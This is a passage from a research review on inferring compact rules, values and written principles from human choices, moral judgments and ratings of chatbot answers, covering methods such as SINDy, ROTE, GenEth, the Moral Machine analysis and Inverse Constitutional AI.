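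The equation also implies that someone whose estimate is above 68% should lower it even after seeing a working phone. Participants with such estimates did lower them, by an average of 0.167 in the first study and 0.085 in the second. But the largest drops the equations allow, for someone certain that the next phone will work, are 0.13 and 0.07. Random error in the reports probably explains part of the difference, since an estimate that is too high by accident tends to be followed by a lower one. Such errors would also produce some drops if participants followed the linear rule.

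In the first study, the new equation explained 20.4% of the variation and the linear rule explained 14.4%. In the second, the figures were 19.6% and 17.4%. Most of the variation remains unexplained, partly because the equation uses the same constants for everyone. There is better evidence from other tasks, where LaFollette and colleagues built the equation into existing models for nine published datasets, including some from bandit tasks, and it improved predictions in eight of them.

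### Small networks as a middle way

In most bandit tasks, participants don't report their estimates, so SINDy can't be applied directly. One solution is to infer the estimates with a neural network that is simple enough to inspect.

Miller and colleagues built a "disentangled" recurrent network with five memory variables, each updated by its own small network. Every channel between them is noisy, and training penalizes each bit of information that gets through. A channel therefore stays open only if it improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Researchers can then plot how each remaining variable changes after each kind of trial.

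The method was first tested on simulated agents whose rules were known. For a Q-learning agent, two of the five variables stayed open. They closely followed the agent's two Q-values, and each changed only when the agent chose the matching option. The method also recovered the structure of an agent that learns instead by tracking its average reward and its preference between the options. On data from real rats, the method fitted behavior about as well as the best hand-made model and an unconstrained network.

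In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) limited the size of the memory instead. Networks with one to four units often predicted the choices of individual people and animals better than classical models, and as well as larger networks. This suggests that a program describing such choices often needs to store only a few numbers.

A network of this size can also be a step toward an equation. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* describes SPICE, which fits a recurrent network to choices and then searches for short equations that describe how the network's memory changes. SPICE recovered known models in simulations. In a two-armed bandit task, its equations for people with depression differed in structure from its equations for people without depression. A model that varies only the constants could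 not have shown this difference.

*Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity* tested whether such formulas can predict choices in a different task. Its formulas came from a task in which people sampled dots from patches to gather information, but they also predicted the choices of 89 people in a separate two-armed bandit task better than a standard model, which gives a bonus to options a person has tried less often. Few other formulas or programs in this field have passed a test on a different task.

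Other networks relax particular assumptions. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* keeps the structure of a classic model and uses networks to learn the uncertain parts. *Flexible inference of learning rules from de novo learning data* (2025) drops the assumption that each update depends only on the latest trial. Its networks predicted the behavior of mice in training better than existing methods did, and the rules the networks learned depended on several past trials.

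However, someone has to choose the network's structure in advance. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this limits what these networks can discover, and instead adds checks on model structure to a program search. A plot of one variable also becomes hard to read when many variables affect each other.

### Rock-paper-scissors

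In a game, a player also has to learn about an opponent. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used an existing dataset in which 411 people made 129,087 choices at rock-paper-scissors. Each game had 300 rounds against one of 15 bots. A win was worth 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Random play is optimal against a perfect opponent, but every bot had a pattern that an attentive player could exploit.

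The team had four language models each make 90,000 choices against the same bots, then used AlphaEvolve to find programs that predicted each player's moves. The search started from a program that gives every move the same probability, and scored candidates on fit and Halstead effort, a measure of code complexity. On the human data, the best program matched a recurrent network and clearly beat a model from behavioral game theory. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1, it also beat the network, perhaps because the network overfitted.

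Many programs fitted almost as well as the best one, so Wang and colleagues interpreted the simplest program on the frontier whose fit was within 0.005 of the best. Fit was again the average probability given to the actual moves.

The program chosen for people consists mainly of a table of values and a count of how often the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors. The table has 27 numbers, which give the value of each move after each combination of the two players' previous moves. The program also has some tendency to repeat moves. The programs for the two Gemini models have a similar table, but they count the opponent's moves separately after each of its possible previous moves, so they keep nine counts instead of three, while the program for GPT 5.1 keeps 27.

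Suppose a bot usually plays rock, then paper, then scissors, in a repeating cycle. Each move comes up a third of the time, so simple counts show no pattern, but counts that depend on the bot's previous move quickly show that paper follows rock. This is consistent with the results, in which these three language models won more often than people and found the bots' patterns sooner. GPT OSS 120B, a weaker model, had the same simple counts as people, and its win rate fell as games went on.

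The rule for choosing programs could exaggerate this difference. If one program gives the actual moves an average probability of 0.400 and another gives them 0.405, the second is about 40 times as likely to produce the moves of a single 300-round game. Over thousands of choices, the evidence for the second program would be overwhelming, yet the rule would still pick the first if it were simpler. People might track a bot's transitions a little, but the rule could reject a program that included this because it was longer. The value table also lets people exploit some transitions without explicitly predicting the opponent, though probably more slowly.

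As a check on the selection, the researchers had a language model read all the programs on the frontiers for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the programs that fitted well tracked the opponent, which supports the claim that both kinds of player do so, but not the claim about how much detail each one tracks. In another check, the human program predicted the language models worse than their own programs did, and the models' programs predicted people worse than the human program did. This is good evidence that people and the models differ, though exactly how is uncertain.

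Wang and colleagues call the programs "mechanistic hypotheses" and say the programs may not match the causes of the players' moves. The human program describes an average player, and experts may well track opponents in more detail than it does. People and language models played for the same points, so their programs differ in strategy rather than in goals.

### Routines as code

Some behavior can be predicted without modeling learning or goals. For example, an observer can predict that a pedestrian will wait for the green light and then cross without knowing where the pedestrian is going. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ROTE, a system based on this idea. Given part of someone's behavior, ROTE uses a language model to write many short Python programs that could have produced it. It then uses Bayesian inference to weight the programs by how well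 they predict each action, and combines the predictions of the most probable ones to predict what the person will do next.

Each program predicts one action at every step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the others to allow for mistakes. Suppose a household robot picks up a toy, and two programs are equally probable: "tidy the toys in the bedroom" and "put the toys on the living-room chairs". The robot then goes to a chair, which only the second program predicted. With ε = 0.1 and five possible actions, this step had a probability of 0.9 under the second program and 0.025 under the first. The odds are now 36 to 1 in favor of the second program, or about 97%.

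Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with three alternatives. Behavior cloning trains a network to copy actions. AutoToM has a language model propose beliefs and goals, then works out which of them best explain the actions. The third asks a language model what will happen next. They tested all four methods in a grid world with colored blocks and in a simulated household. ROTE was up to 50% more accurate than the alternatives, both on behavior like that already observed and out of sample. In the grid world, it also predicted people's actions about as accurately as other people did, and better than all three alternatives.

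The 50% figure is the largest gain, not the average. The grid world also favored ROTE, because its artificial agents followed ten handwritten routines of the same general form as the programs ROTE searches for. The results for people and for the household robot are more persuasive, since neither followed a known script. The comparison was also fair in its use of language models. ROTE used one small model throughout, while the two alternatives that also relied on language models were scored on their best result from several.

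ROTE recovers a policy, which has the same limits as the driver's rule of turning left at the church. If the traffic light breaks and never turns green, a pedestrian who follows the rule "wait for green, then cross" will never cross.

### Values, learning rules and habits

Most of what these studies recover belongs to the planner.

| Recovered part | Where it appears | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
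| Estimated reward of each option | Bandit and rock-paper-scissors programs | A belief |
| Rules for updating and forgetting | Bandit programs, phone equation | A learning rule |
| Counts of an opponent's moves | Rock-paper-scissors programs | A belief about someone else |
| "Wait for green, then cross" | ROTE | A routine |
| Tendency to repeat a choice | People in both kinds of task | A habit, or a liking for repetition |
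| Attraction to new options | Monkeys | A value, or a way of exploring |

The repetition term could reflect either habit or enjoyment of repeating, because both lead to the same formula. Suppose each point raises a key's softmax score by 0.05, and having pressed the key last time raises it by 0.5. Repeating then counts for as much as ten extra points. The term's label in the program, "perseveration", suggests a habit, but a person who enjoyed repeating a key as much as earning ten points would make the same choices. The label comes from the literature that the language model learned from, not from the behavioral data.

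The monkeys' interest in new images is a more promising case. The experimenters sometimes replaced one of three images with a new one whose chance of reward the monkey did not know. Earlier models added a bonus to the new image's estimated reward, as if the monkey expected a high chance of reward. The bonus then faded at the same rate as any other estimate. These models consistently underestimated how strongly the monkeys preferred new images at first. Eight of the nine discovered programs instead kept a separate novelty score that faded at its own rate.

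This counts against the idea that the monkeys were merely optimistic about new images. It doesn't show whether they like novelty for its own sake or follow a built-in rule to explore. An experimenter could tell human participants a new option's exact chance of reward. If they were still drawn to it, they would not be seeking information about rewards, though they could still be acting out of habit.

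A planner learned in a paid bandit task could still help recover values, but only if the person uses the same planner elsewhere, as Shah and colleagues' method assumes. Kasenberg and colleagues found quite different learning rules in similar-looking tasks. People seemed to overwrite old rewards, while flies and rats learned at several speeds. The species and the tasks varied together, so the results do not show how much one person's learning rule changes between tasks. If it changes a lot, a planner recovered from key presses would be a poor guide to what the commuter wants from her route.

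## Rules recovered from moral and value judgments

Gambles and key presses reveal values only indirectly, through what people do for money or points. Researchers can also ask people which of two actions is right and search for a rule that explains the answers.

### Clauses from ethicists' verdicts

Inductive logic programming is a form of program induction in which the program is a set of logical clauses that must cover every positive example and no negative one. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) used it to turn ethicists' judgments about particular cases into a general principle.

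One GenEth problem is whether a car should take control from its driver. An ethicist scores each action on five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. A score is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. GenEth subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's. If a driver is speeding badly for no good reason, the ethicist prefers taking control, which scores 4 higher on the speed limit and 2 lower on autonomy. Swapping the two actions gives a negative example.

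The search starts with a clause so permissive that it covers every example. It then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the clause covers no negative examples. If some positive examples drop out, the search adds another clause for them. Six cases produced five clauses, and an action is preferable if it satisfies any of them. One clause reads:

speed limit ≥ 1 and imminent harm ≥ −1

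Suppose a new driver is slightly over the speed limit, so that taking control is better by 2 on the speed limit and makes no difference to harm. This satisfies the clause, so the car should take control. If the driver is rushing a passenger to hospital, taking control is still better by 2 on the speed limit but worse by 2 on harm. The clause fails and no other clause supports taking control, so the car should leave the driver in control.

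Another clause, "staying in lane ≥ 1", has no exceptions, even for emergencies. Suppose a person is standing in the road and the car could take control and swerve into an empty lane. Swerving satisfies the clause on imminent harm, but driving straight on satisfies the clause on lanes, so the principle ranks the two actions equally. None of the six cases involved a conflict between staying in lane and saving someone's life, so fitting them did not require an exception. Because the clause is readable, an ethicist can spot the gap and add the missing case.

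GenEth also helps find missing vocabulary. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, it prompts the ethicist to add a new duty or use a finer scale.

To test the principles, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 questions from four domains. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. But about 60% of the questions were training cases, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed in 85% of their answers. Someone also has to make much of the moral judgment when assigning the scores, before the search begins, such as deciding that delaying a hospital trip counts as −2 on harm.

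### How people infer moral rules

Children face a similar problem. They see adults make particular choices and have to work out principles that also cover people they have never met. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model this as Bayesian inference about how much a person cares about others. In their model, a person's utility is

U = w × own welfare + (1 − w) × Σ αⱼ × welfare of person j

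The weight αⱼ on another person is a sum of weights on principles, such as caring about kin, one's group and people in general. Two more principles cover people who cooperate with each other. Suppose a woman puts a weight of 0.5 on herself, 0.3 on kin, 0.1 on her group and 0.1 on everyone. Her brother, who belongs to her group, gets 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5, and a stranger from another group gets 0.1. She will give up 10 units of welfare if her brother gains more than 20 or a stranger gains more than 100.

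The model uses six weights to predict how she would treat anyone whose relationship to her is known. It also has an extra term for attachments that the principles don't explain, such as fondness for one particular outsider. The learner assumes that members of a group have similar weights, so observing a few of them helps it predict the rest.

In a simulated society of 20 agents, the learner mostly saw choices by its own relatives and group. It quickly recovered their weights but remained uncertain about the other group's. The simulated agents followed the model's own equations, so the result shows that this kind of learning is possible, not that children learn this way.

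In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues explain fine moral distinctions with the size principle, which also appears in research on how children learn words. When two rules fit the examples, the narrower one becomes more probable with each new example that fits both, because if the broad rule were true, it would be a coincidence for every example to fit the narrow one too.

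Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested how 480 adults infer whom a rule applies to. Participants saw an island with two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, and about a third of each group wore ribbons. A video then marked four ribbon-wearers from one group as breaking a rule, and participants judged whether the rule also applied to the other group.

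If the marked group makes up 20% of the island, each violation is five times as probable under a rule for that group alone as under a rule for everyone. Four violations therefore favor the narrow rule by 5⁴, or 625 to 1. If the group makes up 80% of the island, four violations favor the narrow rule by only about 2.4 to 1.

| Marked group's share of the island | Size principle, equal priors | Participants who applied the rule to that group alone |
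|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.8% | 54% |
| 50% | 94% | 45% |
| 80% | 71% | 43% |

The last column gives shares of trials, excluding the 12% whose responses Partington and colleagues could not interpret. Participants' choices shifted in the predicted direction, but favored broad rules much more often than the size principle alone implies. A preference for short rules could explain this, since "no ribbons" is shorter than "no ribbons for Glerks". Participants may also have doubted that the four violations were a random sample. In a second study, with 120 children, those aged 7 and 8 used the group sizes, while those aged 5 and 6 mostly chose broad rules regardless of group size.

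People also expect rules to take certain forms. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) discusses the finding that after a single example of someone deliberately causing an outcome, people infer that the rule forbids causing it but not allowing it to happen. One example is too little evidence for the size principle to explain this inference. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people expect a new rule to have this form because most rules they learn do.

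GRACE, the system that writes reward code from demonstrations, needed negative examples to exclude rules that were too broad. A search for moral rules can use the size principle to exclude some of these with positive examples alone, as long as the searcher knows how the examples were sampled.

### Finding the terms a moral formula lacks

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, people around the world judged whom a self-driving car should spare when it must kill someone. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) analyzed 15,226,477 of these judgments, all on dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

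The starting formula had 22 terms. It gave a value to each of 20 kinds of character, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog, and added up the values on each side. It then subtracted one penalty if saving that side required the car to swerve, and another if that side was crossing illegally. Softmax turned the two totals into a probability of saving each side. A neural network with over 3,000 parameters predicted the judgments better, so the formula had missed some predictable pattern in them.

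The formula's largest errors can help find a missing term, but they can also come from bad data. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans rather than a dog and three cats, compared with between 11% and 26% in 44 similar dilemmas. Chance alone could hardly produce such a gap with 649 independent answers, so a recording fault or repeated answers seem more likely.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the formula with the network's predictions rather than with the raw data. The network learns from many similar dilemmas, so it tends to smooth out such oddities. It predicted 17% for the dilemma with the cats.

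The formula's and the network's predictions differed most when a human was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally on the other side. In one such dilemma, the formula predicted that 70% of people would let the car kill the human, while the network predicted 27% and the true figure was 30%. The two penalties had outweighed the human's higher value in the formula, so the researchers added a term for saving humans over animals regardless of the other circumstances. They repeated the process four times.

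| Model | Accuracy on held-out dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Two penalties only | 63.0% |
| Character values only | 71.9% |
| Both (22 terms) | 75.6% |
| Plus six contrasts, such as humans against animals and young against old | 76.0% |
| Plus contrasts for doctors and pregnant women, and finer age groups | 76.4% |
| Plus combinations of two conditions | 76.4% |
| Plus combinations of three conditions | 76.8% |
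| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Table of the most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is an optimistic upper limit, because the table was scored on the same answers used to build it. No model can reach 100%, since people give different answers to the same dilemma.

The final formula matched the network's accuracy but fell slightly short on another measure of fit. This is good evidence that a readable rule with the right terms can match a neural network on moral judgments. However, those terms were easier to find because the Moral Machine's designers had built the dilemmas around those first six contrasts. Agrawal and colleagues identified two of them from the errors, then added all six.

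Preregistered experiments with 2,086 new participants tested three later discoveries. When the choice was between a human and a dog, people saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other humans. People also penalized children less for crossing illegally if no adult was with them, although one of the four predicted differences was not significant. In the third experiment, when there was no crossing signal, people gave the benefit of the doubt to an athlete or a woman in the car's path, but not to a large person or a man. All eight predictions for this experiment held. Because these tests used new data, they matter more than the extra 1.2 points of accuracy.

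The formula describes the judgments well but does not show which of its parts are values. Agrawal and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning in the third case, where people may first decide whom they want to save and then decide who is at fault. If so, the term describes the planner rather than a value. Many participants might also disown a term that favors fit people over fat ones if they saw it written down, and a readable formula makes it possible to ask them.

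### Weights on named values

Other researchers start with a list of named values and infer how much each person cares about them. The method in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) first learns what each value means in a given setting from comparisons such as "this route is more sustainable than that one". It then uses each agent's behavior to infer how much weight the agent gives each value.

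One test of the method used simulated drivers in a road network based on Shanghai's, where the values were sustainability, comfort and efficiency. For a driver whose true weights were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, the method recovered 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. A reader would wrongly conclude that this driver cares somewhat about sustainability. Yet the recovered weights led to the same choice of routes and ranked 95% of random pairs of trips correctly.

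The error arose because fast roads also save fuel in this network, so a driver who wants to save time looks like one who wants to save fuel. Roads that were fast but used more fuel would make it possible to tell the two apart. In another simulation, with firefighters, the values conflicted more often and the method recovered the weights almost exactly.

The method assumes that each agent adds up its values with fixed weights. Anderson and Anderson rejected this assumption for duties because they had proved in earlier work that weights alone cannot capture how duties interact. In the driving example, a formula could need an exception for hospital trips, which no fixed weight on speeding can express.

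A whole society may need several sets of weights. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) sort agents into groups that share weights, then score the grouping on representativeness and conciseness. Representativeness is the average share of an agent's comparisons that its group's weights reproduce. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree. Giving every agent its own group would make representativeness high, but conciseness would be close to zero if any two agents nearly agreed. The experiments again used synthetic environments, so they don't show how many groups a real society would need.

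### Are human values compact?

All these methods look for short rules, but many AI safety researchers doubt that a short rule can describe what people value. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people judge options by many criteria that often conflict, and that it is hard to say how much each one matters, for example whether one matters three times as much as another. Explicit calculation can work in narrow engineering or business decisions, but according to the paper, it is doubtful that anyone could write down values for an AI that has to act in the real world.

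De Font-Reaulx gives a list that makes this view plausible. People value fast cars, burgers, freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and a goal for Liverpool, and nothing obvious connects them. But he thinks that the appearance of disorder is misleading, because people value most things for what they lead to. He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. The impact on xᵢ is how much o changes the expected value from xᵢ, given the person's beliefs. His example is a scorpion in the bedroom. If someone has no feelings about scorpions as such, values a sting at −50, and thinks the scorpion raises the chance of being stung from 0 to 20%, the scorpion is worth −10. The same calculation works for catastrophes that have never happened.

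This is a strong argument that people's values are more predictable than a bare list suggests, but it does not show that they are compact. The formula needs r for everything a person values for its own sake, and that list could still be long. Wanting Liverpool to score, for example, may not follow from any other value, unlike wanting a car to get to work. Much of the remaining complexity is in beliefs about the world, such as what scorpions do. This is less of a problem because a machine can learn such facts without studying anyone's values. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how long the list of basic values is once the facts are known.

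*Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) traces values partly to innate features of the mind and partly to the development of society, and proposes separating the two. A program for the innate part could be short even if one for the social part is long.

Surveys offer some evidence that people's values share a structure. *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026) summarizes Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts values into ten types, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The types form a circle in which neighbors tend to go together and opposites conflict, and researchers have found this structure in more than 80 countries. But the ten labels do not specify how to make choices, and a program that used them would need definitions that could take up most of its length.

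### Accuracy against rule length

The Moral Machine formulas come close to showing how accuracy on new cases changes with the length of the rule. Adding two penalties to 20 character values raised accuracy by 3.7 points, while adding the next six terms raised it by only 0.4. This rapid drop in gains is consistent with a short rule being enough, though it may not settle the dispute.

However, the curve depends on the test as well as the people. The designers generated the dilemmas from 20 kinds of character and a few conditions, so even someone with very complicated values could express only a small part of those values. Rare but important values also have little effect on average accuracy. If a value decides one case in a thousand, leaving it out lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if that case is a catastrophe.

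The curve also depends on the vocabulary, as description length does. "Humans against animals" is a single term if the language has words for both. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that each of the six contrasts would need interactions of at least 20 variables if it were built from the 20 separate characters.

If a short rule reaches the accuracy ceiling, the judgments have a short description in the rule language, even if the search missed other rules. Accuracy that keeps rising with rule length is weaker evidence that values are complex, because the search may have missed a good short rule or lacked the right terms. Some of the extra length may also describe biases rather than values. Pooling people's judgments adds length too, because the rule has to cover disagreements between them.

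A better test would follow one group of people across many areas of life, such as medical care, family duties and treatment of animals, and record how much longer the program gets with each new area. It would favor de Font-Reaulx's view if later areas needed few new terms, and the view that values are complex if each needed about as many as the first. The games people invented in Davidson and colleagues' study suggest that the answer could be mixed, since a few structures were very common and half appeared only once.

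### What people say and what they do

Even a rule that predicted moral judgments perfectly might not describe how people act. Moral Machine participants gave up nothing by answering, no one's life depended on their choices, and they could think for as long as they liked. The dilemmas that Agrawal and colleagues analyzed also didn't include the participants themselves. Those data therefore can't be used to estimate how much a person would sacrifice to protect strangers, which is the weight on oneself in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model. A machine that learned only from such judgments might overestimate how much people are willing to give up.

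People can judge outcomes they have never faced and could not bring about, so their judgments reveal values that their behavior never shows. Judgments are also less affected than behavior by habit, lack of time or ignorance of the alternatives. But other things distort them, such as a wish to look good or sensitivity to wording. Ratings of chatbot answers are also judgments, and researchers extract written principles from them too.

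Suppose a man says that every child matters equally but spends all his spare money on his own children. His spending may show what he really values, or it may be a lapse he regrets. We cannot tell which from his words and spending alone, just as we cannot separate planners from rewards using behavior alone in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. A rule fitted to both his words and his spending would have to assume when to trust each, and he should be able to read that assumption and object to it.

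## Written principles recovered from ratings of AI answers

Pairwise ratings of chatbot answers don't come with a list of attributes, such as the cost and duration of a commute, so researchers looking for a rule must also work out which attributes it should use. Several research groups have used language models to read the answers and propose rules in plain English, such as "select the more polite answer".

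### Inverse Constitutional AI

In constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model judges answers by it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the process by starting from the ratings and searching for the constitution. Their method, ICAI, has five steps:

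1. A language model reads one rated pair at a time and proposes principles that would explain the rating.
2. The software converts each principle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and groups similar principles into clusters.
3. It keeps one random principle from each cluster, which removes most duplicates.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and answers "first", "second" or "not relevant".
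5. The software drops principles that don't help to reproduce the ratings or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect answers and keeps the top few.

Suppose there are 65 pairs. "Select the more concise answer" is relevant to 60 of them and right on 35, so it scores 35 − 25 = 10. "Select the answer with bullet points" is relevant to only 20 but right on 16, so it scores 16 − 4 = 12 and ranks higher.

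To test a constitution, Findeis and colleagues give the whole list of principles to a language model, the judge, and ask it to pick the better answer in each pair. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the judge's pick matches the original rating, and guessing would give 50%.

They created three synthetic datasets from known rules, each with 30 pairs of answers. The ratings in one followed arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs and lemon over raspberry ice cream. The ratings in another favored truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third reversed those ratings. They also used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs that four people each rated. They used 65 of those pairs to find principles and another 65 to test them.

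| Ratings | Judge | Agreement without principles | Agreement with recovered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Truthful, helpful, polite | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 92.2% |
| The same, reversed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 84.4% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-4o | 27% | 66.4% |

The synthetic results show that ICAI can find planted rules, although the test used the same 30 pairs as the search. On the real AlpacaEval ratings, the principles made GPT-4o slightly worse at matching the raters' choices, because its judgments already matched most of their preferences.

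The 66.4% in the last row is lower than the score of about 73% that GPT-4o would have got from the single instruction "pick the answer you would normally reject". Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles are enough to put the model into an "opposite persona", which reverses its judgments even on pairs that the principles don't cover. If so, much of the 66.4% comes from reversing GPT-4o's own preferences, and little from the content of the principles.

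Findeis and colleagues also fine-tuned PairRM, a neural reward model with 400 million weights, on the same small datasets. It scored 69.2% on AlpacaEval, about the same as the constitution, and 100% on all three synthetic sets, where it too was tested on its training pairs. It did poorly on the reversed AlpacaEval ratings, probably because the dataset was too small to undo its earlier training. The researchers expect that a reward model trained on a lot of data could beat ICAI.

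To study individuals, the researchers chose two visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. The visitors had different tastes and had rated 9 and 12 pairs of answers. Three principles recovered from each person's ratings improved agreement with those ratings but worked poorly on the other person's. The researchers had no separate pairs for testing, so the principles may partly reflect chance patterns in so few ratings.

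They also studied groups in PRISM, a dataset of conversations that often concern values or controversial topics. People born in one region liked the model Mistral-7b more than other raters did, and their principles suggested they preferred its concise answers. People from another region disliked Llama-2-7b, and their principles often favored more detail.

### Principles that are too narrow

ICAI never rewrites a principle after proposing it, so its results depend on how good the proposed principles are. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found that it had produced a principle about a hot sauce, "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq". They asked the language model for more general principles and kept the one closest to the center of each cluster instead of a random one. A second version also grouped similar pairs before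 asking for principles.

The second version raised agreement from 71.2% to 76.2% on pairs whose two answers had clearly different quality scores. On Anthropic's harmlessness ratings, where the answers often differ only subtly, agreement was essentially unchanged (60.65% to 60.75%).

Henneking and Beger also gave the judge irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats over dogs. With these principles, agreement was 47% on the clear pairs, about chance, so the recovered principles added about 29 points. On the harmlessness ratings, agreement was 56.6%, so the recovered principles added only about four points. Other reports of agreement would be much easier to interpret if they included this control.

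### Learned rubrics

A rubric is a list of scoring criteria. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) have a language model write criteria for one rated pair of answers, check whether a judge using them picks the higher-rated answer, and revise the criteria up to ten times if it does not. An algorithm then selects criteria that overlap as little as possible. After 70 pairs, new criteria mostly repeated old ones. The result was about 60 criteria under five headings.

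The table compares judges with and without such rubrics to neural reward models from the Skywork series. The average covers four benchmarks, including RewardBench 2.

| Judge or reward model | RewardBench 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no rubric | 74.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, ICAI principles | 79.7% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, learned rubric | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, learned rubric | 86.9% | 88.9% |
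| Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 82.0% |
| Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B | 86.5% | 90.9% |

The Qwen-based reward model was trained on 26 million pairs, about 370,000 times as many as the 70 used to produce the rubric. Xie and colleagues conclude that the information in human preferences is highly compressible. But Qwen3-8B scored 74.4% with no rubric, so most of its accuracy came from earlier training, and the 70 pairs added 6.5 points. The rubric was barely better than ICAI's principles on average, and the stronger reward model beat every rubric-guided judge.

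The rubrics transferred well. Average accuracy differed by at most 1.2 points between rubrics learned from human ratings and those learned from GPT-4's scores. On another benchmark, a rubric learned from general conversation raised accuracy by 6.6 points on chat, 2.6 on math and 2.1 on code.

Other methods change what the rubric contains or who writes it. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) learns a fixed set of criteria for judging generated images. It gives each criterion a weight and removes the least useful criteria with a regression that penalizes large weights. The weighted criteria come closest to the short formulas of symbolic regression, although a model still has to apply each one.

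In *CDRRM* (2026), by contrast, one trained network writes new criteria for each context and another judges by them. People can read the criteria for any one decision, but there is no single list to inspect in advance. *C2* (2026) trains a reward model on misleading rubrics as well as helpful ones. With Qwen3-8B it averaged 78.5%, as good as a similar system that got its rubrics from a model four times as large.

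### What audits of ratings have found

A rule that predicts only moderately well can still expose a problem in the data. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles, picked out the suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 pairs of answers. The principle "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched the raters' choice in 57% of the Chatbot Arena pairs to which it applied and 58% of those in PRISM. A principle favoring numbered lists matched 62% to 73% of choices across three datasets, though it applied to fewer pairs.

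A preference for "a definitive stance without nuance" matched the ratings 57% of the time in Chatbot Arena but 49% in PRISM. It matched 59% in AlpacaEval, but that figure comes from about 70 pairs and could easily be due to chance.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) find features first and then use a language model to describe them. They convert both answers in each pair to embeddings, subtract one from the other, and train a small network called a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The network represents each pair with about four active features out of 32. A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

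This study offers the best comparison with neural reward models trained on the same ratings. Movva and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The readable features averaged 0.672 across the datasets, while a fine-tuned reward model with 3 billion weights averaged 0.766, so the features captured about two thirds of the model's improvement over guessing. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of this work, found that 5 to 10 concepts captured much of the signal in six datasets. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as math, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right.

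| Dataset | Feature of an answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34% |

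Raters in different settings want different things, so a developer who mixes these datasets may train a model on contradictory signals. The most worrying case is the preference against refusals in Chatbot Arena. Where the refusal feature was strong, the refused requests were typically toxic and the winning answer often contained unsafe content. ICAI had not found this preference.

The sustainability result shows how a short description can mislead. When Movva and colleagues read the examples from Community Alignment, a dataset built to cover diverse values, they found that the answers had brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant. So the result isn't good evidence that the raters don't care about the environment, especially since 75% of them placed themselves in the political center or on the left. A better rule would be "don't raise sustainability when the question isn't about it".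 A reward model that learned the shorter rule could give low scores to good answers to environmental questions.

### The interpreter is part of the rule

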